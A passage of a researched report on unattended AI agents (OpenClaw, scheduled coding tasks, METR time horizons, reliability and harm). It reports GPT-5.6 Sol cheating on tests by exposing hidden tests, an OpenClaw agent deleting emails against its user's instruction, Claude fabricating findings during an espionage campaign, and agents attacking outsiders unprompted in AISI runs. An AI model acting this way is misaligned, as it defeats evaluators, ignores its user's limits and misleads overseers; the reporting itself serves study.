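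OpenClaw combines most of these methods in a personal assistant. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began it as a weekend project, and Willison (2026) dates its first commit (saved change to the code) to 25 November 2025. He first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot, before renaming it OpenClaw. It runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read email, browse the web, edit files and run shell commands.

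The feature that makes it seem to act on its own initiative is the heartbeat, a scheduled call to the model. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. Each heartbeat goes through these steps:

1. The scaffold checks for a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If the file exists but is effectively empty, the scaffold skips the call to save money.
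2. Otherwise, it sends the model a fixed prompt to read the checklist and follow it strictly. The prompt adds, "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats."
3. The model decides whether anything needs attention. If so, it can use its tools as in any other run.
4. If not, it replies HEARTBEAT_OK, and the scaffold discards the reply.

A user might ask for an inbox check every 30 minutes and a calendar check every two hours. The scaffold would then send both tasks at 10:00 but only the inbox check at 10:30. If the checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, is missing, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do. The agent can edit the checklist if the user tells it to, and the user can give it standing permission to replace a stale one. This gives the agent some control over its future work, though the schedule still determines when that work starts.

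Checking for work costs money even when there is nothing to do. By default, each heartbeat sends the history of the main conversation. With a history of 50,000 tokens, 48 heartbeats a day would send at least 2.4 million tokens. A user can avoid sending most of these tokens by starting each heartbeat in a fresh session.

OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory in Markdown files, which are plain text with simple formatting. The agent can read yesterday's notes and search older ones, and the user can open and correct the same files. Chen had suggested much the same approach for AutoGPT.

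Users extend the agent with *skills*, packages of instructions that can also contain code. They share thousands of skills on a site called ClawHub, and the agent can also write its own.

### Were better models the difference?

An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that "none of the individual pieces are new". Programmers already had cron, plug-ins, stored memory and ways to connect software to chat apps. According to the essay, Steinberger combined them just as models became able to carry out the many-step plans that AutoGPT had failed to complete.

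The first half of the argument is well supported. Cron is much older than language models, AutoGPT could already act without approval and save its history, and Huntley's loop stored notes in files months before OpenClaw existed.

The evidence that better models caused OpenClaw's surge in late January 2026 is weaker. O'Reilly names Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but both came out after the surge began, so they can't have caused it. Earlier models could have, since Willison thinks coding agents became really good in November 2025, the month Steinberger started OpenClaw. But nobody in these accounts tested whether OpenClaw failed on an older model, so the case depends on timing.

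GitHub stars don't prove that an agent works. OpenClaw gained 25,000 in one day and had over 114,000 after two months, but AutoGPT had passed 100,000 sooner even though it barely worked. Stronger evidence for OpenClaw is that people were still using it a year later and companies were building on it.

Better models also can't explain why OpenClaw in particular took off, because Claude Code and Codex users had the same models. O'Reilly itself credits three design choices: people could reach the agent in apps they already used, it started work unprompted, and anyone could add to it. Most likely, better models made such an assistant useful, and Steinberger's design made people want this one. That still supports the view that the scaffold was not scarce, since other developers could copy his design and wait for the same models.

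Happy users wrote most of the many reports of useful work. The O'Reilly essay describes its author's agent, Jarvis, which wrote code, ran daily team meetings and deployed software to Amazon's cloud. On OpenClaw's website, one user says the agent misread his reply and started a dispute with his insurer, which then took another look at his case. He was grateful, but he benefited from the agent's mistake only by chance.

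### Moltbook, OpenAI and the foundation

OpenClaw agents could also join Moltbook, a social network exclusively for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Willison called it "the most interesting place on the internet right now", and O'Reilly reports that it grew to over 1.5 million agent accounts. Not all of these agents were necessarily acting independently, because one person can register several and tell them what to post. On a related dating site, MoltMatch, one agent reportedly made a profile for its owner and began screening matches without being asked.

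By 15 February, OpenClaw had 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits from 600 contributors. Steinberger announced that day that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the server, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also approached him, but he said he chose OpenAI for access to the "latest toys". Critics questioned whether he was selling out, since part of OpenClaw's appeal was that people could keep their data out of a large company's cloud.

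The OpenClaw Foundation is now a US non-profit that employs the core team and keeps the code under the MIT licence. According to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation, "Peter keeps making the calls", especially technical ones. OpenAI employs him and is a major donor, so it has some influence over the project even though it doesn't own it. That influence is limited because the licence lets anyone who dislikes the project's direction copy the code and develop their own version.

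### Exposed installations and malicious skills

An assistant that can read someone's email and run commands is valuable to an attacker. O'Reilly reports that security researchers found 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. More than 15,000 of them had a flaw that would let an attacker run commands remotely. O'Reilly blames a default setting that accepted connections from any network without a password. In early March 2026, researchers disclosed an attack that could take over an installation if its user merely visited a web page.

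O'Reilly doesn't name the researchers who counted the installations, so the figures are hard to check. An exposed installation also hasn't necessarily been broken into.

Skills give attackers another way in, because their code can use whatever permissions the agent already has. O'Reilly reports over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, again without naming who counted them. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports a later count by the security company Acronis, which found more than 575 skills posing as utilities. They installed programs that steal information, mine cryptocurrency or give an attacker access to the computer. The two counts may overlap, and the lower one doesn't show that the problem shrank. Neither measures how many people installed the skills.

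OpenAI has since arranged an outside audit of OpenClaw's code through one of its programmes. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical. The developers repaired all the flaws they could act on. One lesson, especially for always-on agents, is that when a user withdraws a permission, the scaffold has to enforce the change on tasks already under way, not just check permissions at the start. An audit of OpenClaw's code can't stop someone from uploading a malicious skill.

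The difficulty remained in November 2026, when Perry (2026) described the agent as very useful but a major security challenge in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*. Running OpenClaw in a sandbox or denying it access to accounts reduces the risk but also limits what it can do.

### OpenClaw at the end of 2026

OpenClaw has no paid version. It connects to 29 chat channels and has phone apps that let users approve an agent's actions remotely. In November 2026, the project introduced shared sessions that a team can steer and a way to use new models without updating the software. It plans to hold a conference in Shenzhen on 4–6 December. Microsoft has released Scout, a business assistant that uses OpenClaw's technology, and Nvidia offers a version of OpenClaw that installs with Nvidia's open models.

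OpenClaw's user numbers are uncertain. The foundation has claimed 4.5 million new "claws" a week but doesn't define a claw, while OpenClaw's website cites a magazine profile's figure of half a million systems running it. The two figures presumably count different things.

### What the companies sell

Commercial coding agents now offer the same kinds of trigger. Cursor, which makes a code editor, introduced "always-on agents" in March 2026. Anthropic followed on 14 April, according to *Claude Code Routines*, with a feature it has since renamed cloud scheduled tasks. The feature mainly saves developers the work of managing cron jobs and servers, which those already automating Claude Code had to do themselves, according to Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*.

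| Feature | What can start a run | Must the user's computer be on? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `/loop` | A fixed interval, or a time the model picks | Yes |
| Claude Code desktop task | A schedule | Yes, with the app open |
| Claude Code cloud task | A schedule, a GitHub event or a web request | No |
| Codex automation | A schedule | Yes, for work on a local project |
| Cursor automation | A schedule, a web request, or an event in GitHub, Slack, Linear or PagerDuty | No |

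The products handle results differently. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, Codex puts its findings in an inbox and archives the task if there is nothing to report, much as OpenClaw discards HEARTBEAT_OK. Cursor's *Automations* describes a memory tool that carries lessons from one run to the next.

Anthropic's documentation gives the most detail on how people control scheduled tasks. A cloud task normally starts in auto mode, and if its actions are blocked repeatedly, it stops and waits for a person to answer. The saved prompt counts as the agent's assignment but not as approval for particular actions. A person must approve each change a desktop task tries to make to its own schedule.

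Other defaults are looser. A new cloud task can read from and write to every outside service the developer has connected to her account, unless she removes some. Its commits and Slack messages go out under her name. In the task's history, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Anthropic tells her to read the transcript to find out whether the agent did the work.

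## Why do long tasks fail, and how long can agents now work alone?

The longer a job is, the more chances an agent has to get something wrong. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and nobody fixes them. A job that needs all *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

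An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step job. An agent with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of finishing a job ten times as long, at 693 steps. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the two. For this reason, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

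Repairs help in the same way. If an agent gets 99% of steps right at first, then notices and fixes 90% of its errors before going on, 99.9% of its steps end up right with the same model. The table shows how often a job succeeds at that starting accuracy when the agent repairs different shares of its errors.

| Errors repaired | Steps right in the end | 100-step job | 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
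| None | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Tests matter so much to coding agents because they make these repairs possible. When an edit breaks something, the agent can learn of it from a failing test and try again. An agent that misreads a market report gets no such signal.

A check at the end of a job also works, but it costs more. If a good test can detect a finished job, a developer can let the agent start over until it passes. Five attempts at a job with a 37% success rate give about a 90% chance of at least one success, and the agent needs about two and a half attempts on average. The failed attempts have to be harmless, which is usually true of code on a separate branch but not of emails to customers.

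### Ord's half-life model

Most tasks don't come with a count of steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured their length by the time a person would need. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

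The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. For 80% success, a task can be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long as the half-life. For 90%, it can be about a seventh as long as the half-life, and for 99%, about a seventieth.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a half-life of 59 minutes, Ord's curve predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes, and the difference is well within the noise.

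### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task and fits a falling curve to the success rates, with human time on a logarithmic scale. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

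An agent is typically several times faster than a human on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would usually finish sooner, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours of a new freelancer's time.

Ord's half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.5 less well. On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so the model predicts 80% success on tasks of 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figure for 80% success as 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, Ord's model predicts a failure rate of about 6%, whereas METR's curve gives 20%.

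Chance could explain some of this error. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours, and a half-life at the low end would put the 80% horizon at 35 minutes. But the error was large enough that other explanations are worth considering.

### Is a long task a chain or a stronger opponent?

By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant failure rate. He was persuaded by a reanalysis of METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, *k*:

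S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With *k* = 1, this is the half-life model. With *k* below 1, the risk of failure per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. In the reanalysis, *k* was below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. It was about 0.37 for people, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, instead of modelling the task as a chain of subtasks. In the simplest version, the agent succeeds with probability 1/(1 + t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length makes it harder, but not necessarily as hard as completing two of the original tasks in a row. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost exactly.

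All of these curves agree at 50%, and they were hard to tell apart on METR's early data. They disagree about the high success rates that someone would want from an unattended agent. Here is what each implies for Opus 4.5, given its 50% horizon of 289 minutes:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Difficulty rating | 72 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
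| METR's fitted curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

The 99% horizons in the last column are too uncertain to rely on. METR declines to publish horizons at that level because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would distort the result. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". A developer who wants a job to fail no more than once in a hundred nights can't use a published time horizon to work out how long that job can be.

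The explanations also imply different remedies. Checking each step should help a great deal if long tasks fail because they have more steps. If they fail because they are harder, a check may reveal errors that the agent can't fix.

### Repeating the same task

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce Ord's declining risk even if the risk stayed constant during each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with an agent half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent then succeeds on 36% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. With a single half-life, a 36% success rate at four hours would fall to 13% at eight. The agent looks steadier on the longer tasks only because almost all of its successes at that length are on easy tasks.

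Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. If risk seems to decline across a set of tasks, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Ord had raised the possibility himself in a footnote in 2025. (AI assistants did much of Zhao's mathematics, which Zhao reports having checked, but this point is a standard one in survival analysis.)

Running the agent several times on the same task gives more information than running it once. *Pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If it solves a particular task with probability *p*, its pass^k is *p*^*k*, and its overall pass^k is the average over tasks. This measure suits a nightly job whose results nobody inspects. When a test can pick out a good attempt, the chance of at least one success matters more.

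METR gives a revealing example. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed third half the time, then:

- Success in one attempt: 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 50%
- Success in all of four attempts: 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5^4 = 35%
- Success in all of four attempts if every task were a coin flip: 0.5^4 = 6%

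Much of GPT-5's failure rate came from tasks it could not do, rather than from bad luck in a long chain of steps. There were other tasks it could do every time. A developer who can find out which tasks those are can leave the agent to do them alone.

Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría that found a similar pattern across models. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its 50% horizon for a single attempt. It would be four times shorter if the half-life model held and all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

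Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to look for changes in risk within tasks. No model showed clear evidence of declining risk. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the data pointed towards rising risk. On the newer suite, nine of ten strong models showed the same pattern at first, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis also assumes several things that METR's data can't confirm, such as that attempts at the same task are independent.

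Even if the rise is real, agents may be accumulating errors, or the difficulty of tasks may grow faster than the time a human needs to do them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues came close to such an experiment. They gave models simple tasks along with the knowledge and plan needed to solve them, so the models only had to carry out the steps, and then made the tasks longer. In a task of this kind, such as keeping a running total of a long list of numbers, the later steps are no harder than the early ones. The models still failed as the tasks grew, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to mistakes in execution rather than an inability to reason.

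They also found that a model was more likely to make a mistake when its context already contained mistakes from earlier turns, which they call *self-conditioning*. Limits on handling long texts did not fully explain the effect, and larger models were no less prone to it. The effect weakened when models reasoned before answering, and such models could also carry out much longer tasks in a single turn.

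Self-conditioning doesn't change the *p*^*n* formula, because the first unrepaired error already ruins the job. It matters for an agent that repairs its errors, because the record of a mistake can stay in the context after the agent has fixed it. The agent above repairs 90% of its errors and finishes 37% of 1,000-step jobs. If a history of mistakes raised its error rate from 1% to 2% throughout the job, it would finish only about 14%.

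This might be one reason that restarting a coding agent with an empty context can work well. The restart removes old mistakes, but it also removes what the agent has learned, and discarding the model's reasoning badly hurt its performance in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Sinha and colleagues showed that the effect exists, but their tasks were much simpler than repairing a large program, so their result doesn't show how much of an agent's failure rate the effect explains.

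*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, proposes a broader definition of reliability, with four dimensions drawn from safety engineering in fields like aviation, where a good average isn't enough. One is consistency, which pass^k measures. The others are whether an agent copes when conditions change, whether it can recognise that it is likely to fail, and how bad the consequences are when it does. An agent that fails a fifth of its jobs but flags every failure is much easier to leave alone than one that fails a tenth but reports every job as a success.

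The paper warns that better capability does not automatically bring better reliability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, however, concluded that longer time horizons seemed to come mainly from greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Both can be right, because a model that recovers from its errors will finish more tasks on average but may still give different results from one run to the next or fail to detect when a task is beyond its ability.

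### From minutes to more than half a day

METR first estimated, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates for 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release. The last is METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

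| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

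METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the January values differ somewhat from those on its current chart, but the overall trend is the same. In 2023, when AutoGPT came out, the best model had even odds of completing tasks that took a person a few minutes, and three years later the best model had even odds on tasks that took a working day.

The measured growth rate of the horizon depends on the start date and the tasks. METR's doubling time is 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, while the old task suite gave 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about 44 hours in a year if it doubled every 196 days, and to about 200 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

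Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, assuming a seven-month doubling time and a constant failure rate. By the same calculation, the delay would be about 18 months if horizons double every 89 days. It would be longer with a Weibull curve, because the 99% horizon would start at seconds rather than minutes.

### Why the measurement runs out at 16 hours

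To find where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, but it has few left. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so one or two lucky successes among the longest tasks can shift the success-rate curve a long way. METR has also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that would take at least eight hours, and it estimated the length of the rest.

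The interval for Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, said that calling the result "extremely noisy" was no exaggeration. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in its plain agent loop. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated these attempts.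 METR considers none of these values reliable, but it doubts that the model is far ahead of its rivals.

Cheating also makes tests less useful for repairing errors. The calculation in which 90% of errors are fixed assumes that an agent responds to a failing test by correcting its work. If the agent cheats instead, the error remains but the developer sees a passing test.

METR has since turned to other measures. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

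METR had used the speedrun in July to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of effort on each 1% gain in speed. It then let six models work alone, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Agents achieved more than people for the same money only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The human figure is a rough estimate and the contest is a single task, but the task has no fixed answer to look up and an agent can't finish it early.

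### Tests against real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: a program scores every task, none involve other agents, few limit the agent's resources, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers. METR partly agrees. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

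OpenAI's figures on its own research offer a way to check how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, then, agents had even odds of completing tasks about two or three hours long, while METR had estimated 12 hours for a model released in February. The tasks, models and methods differ, so the two figures can't be compared exactly, but a gap this large fits METR's finding that messy work is harder.

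The table also allows a rough estimate of the trend. If we take three and six hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups, the half-life formula gives half-lives of 1.4 and 2.0 hours in March, and 2.7 and 4.0 hours in October. Both nearly doubled in seven months, which is close to METR's original trend of doubling every seven months and much slower than doubling every 89 days. If researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, the true improvement was faster.

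*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from the same month, goes further, arguing that data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than forecasts based on METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening. It finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolations from the chart. Witkin's conclusion still seems too strong, because OpenAI's success rates on real tasks rose a great deal in the same year that METR's horizons did.

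Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. An overall success rate for "four-hour tasks" does not show these differences, much as METR's average does not show that GPT-5 always solved one third of the tasks and never solved another third.

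In September, Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. An unattended agent would have had to notice and repair the same problems itself, and some of those tasks would presumably have failed.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers remain in control and most of the speedup comes from using AI as an assistant. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous AI would soon contribute more.

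Outside AI companies, professional work looks harder still. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested agents in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the benchmark, agents had up to eight hours per task and mostly ran in their makers' scaffolds. Every model scored zero in law. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost an average of $51.41 per task, or about $430 per success.

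Safety filters and the source of the tasks both make the GDPx scores look worse than they otherwise might. The filters blocked some of the work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and without those three fields GPT-6 Astra would have come first. The filters don't explain the zeros in law, however. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have a commercial interest in finding work that models can't yet do.

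### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, contrasts with these figures. Agents ported 535,496 lines of its code in 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 a minute over an eight-hour day, so the engineer can't have supervised by checking each line.

A port suits agents unusually well. The old program already shows what the new one should do, so nobody has to decide what counts as success. Developers can run the same tests on both versions, so an agent can find out when it has broken something and try again. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many agents could solve them in parallel, and much of a port can be divided the same way. But the pieces have to work together, which makes a port harder than a set of unrelated problems.

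The Bun port shows that a very large job is possible when automatic checks can catch most of the errors and one person is on hand for the rest. It doesn't show that an agent can take on any job that would occupy a programmer for months. OpenAI's agents often needed help with jobs that a person would finish in a day, and they have fewer automatic checks to rely on in research.

Agents can now complete much longer tasks alone, but the progress varies by type of work. Since 2023, the length of self-contained programming tasks that agents complete half the time has grown from minutes to about a day. On OpenAI's research tasks, that length is a few hours. In some professional fields, agents rarely succeed at all. Nobody has a trustworthy measurement of 99% reliability on long tasks.

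For the developer with the failing test, an agent that succeeds four nights out of five is already worth running, because she can usually tell from the tests in the morning whether it worked, and a failure costs her only a dollar or two. If she gives it a research question that would take her three hours, she has to read the answer closely to know whether it is right, and by OpenAI's figures she would find it unsatisfactory more than half the time.

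## Must an agent be reliable to do harm?

An unattended agent that fails at more than half the research tasks a person could do in three hours may still do serious harm. It probably has to be reliable to do harm that depends on a long plan going right. ChaosGPT, which was instructed to destroy humanity, got no further than searches and tweets. But reliability matters much less for harm that takes only one success in many attempts, and an unreliable agent is more likely to do harm by mistake.

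### One success in sixty attempts

If a plan has to work the first time, the *p*^*n* arithmetic is reassuring, because a single unrepaired error ruins it. Someone who sends an agent after many targets is in a different position, since all but one of the attempts can fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

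1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 60 give 95%. A thief who needs only one success might therefore use an agent that fails 19 times in 20, even though no employer would keep it.

Benchmarks call this chance *pass@k*, which *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) defines as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The similarly named *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. The two can differ widely. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, an Opus model made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. It passed every attempt on only six tasks (24%), but passed at least once on 17 (68%).

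In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke in fully 85 times, Claude Sonnet 4 61 times, GPT-4o-mini 56 times and a small open-weight Qwen model 25 times. At 25% per attempt, eight independent attempts would give the Qwen model a 90% chance of at least one full break-in. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. Part of the target was a well-known practice application, so success rates against a properly maintained system would probably be much lower.

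### When does another attempt help?

The formula exaggerates the danger when attempts share a reason for failing. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per attempt against half of all targets and no chance against the others. Its average is still 5%, but 60 attempts on one randomly chosen target have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The eight banking tasks that the Opus model never passed may include some that it can't do at all. An attacker who tries 60 different targets again has a 95% chance of at least one success, unless something stops all the attempts, such as a ban on the attacker's account.

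The formula can also understate the danger, because agents may keep their progress from earlier attempts. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, and each try at a step works 10% of the time. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it succeeds in one run in a thousand on average. If it can retry just the step that failed, it needs only about 30 tries in total. A long plan therefore protects the target only if a failure forces the agent to start over.

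Defenders can also end the series of attempts by shutting the agent out. The table assumes that the agent makes up to 60 attempts, that each has a 5% chance of success, and that each failure has some chance of getting it shut out.

| Chance that a failure ends the series | Chance of a success within 60 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% |

Even a defender who notices only one failure in five does a lot of good, provided that noticing it leads to a shutdown.

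### An agent that deleted its user's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. It deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini". Krebs on Security (2026) mentions screenshots of her messages ordering the agent to stop.

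The account is Yue's own, and TechCrunch could not independently verify it, according to a reprint in Powered by AI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*. The cause is even less certain. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, which would have dropped her instruction. Her explanation is plausible, and compaction would not have removed a setting that blocked deletions.

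Yue had come to trust the agent after it behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. But if compaction caused the problem, the test may have missed it, because a small inbox might never fill the context window.

More reliable agents would do less harm of this kind. The formula for repeated attempts works here too, with *p* as the chance of a damaging mistake. An agent that makes a damaging mistake once in every 1,000 actions and takes 500 actions a night has a 39% chance of making at least one that night. This matters less if the user can undo the mistake. Futurism, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff against installing OpenClaw, partly because it might delete data by mistake.

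### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

The agent in Yue's inbox acted against its user's wishes, but the users in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 wanted the harm. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

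Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The agents therefore ran unattended for long stretches, but not for the whole operation.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its output, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign still succeeded against some targets. If each of 30 targets had an independent 5% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach would be about 79%.

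The evidence comes from Anthropic, which sold the model and could see how customers used it. It had unusually good records of what Claude did but could see little of what the attackers did with other tools. Its estimate of how much of the work was automated is also hard for others to check.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In two incidents in July 2026, agents attacked outsiders although nobody had told them to. One involved the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

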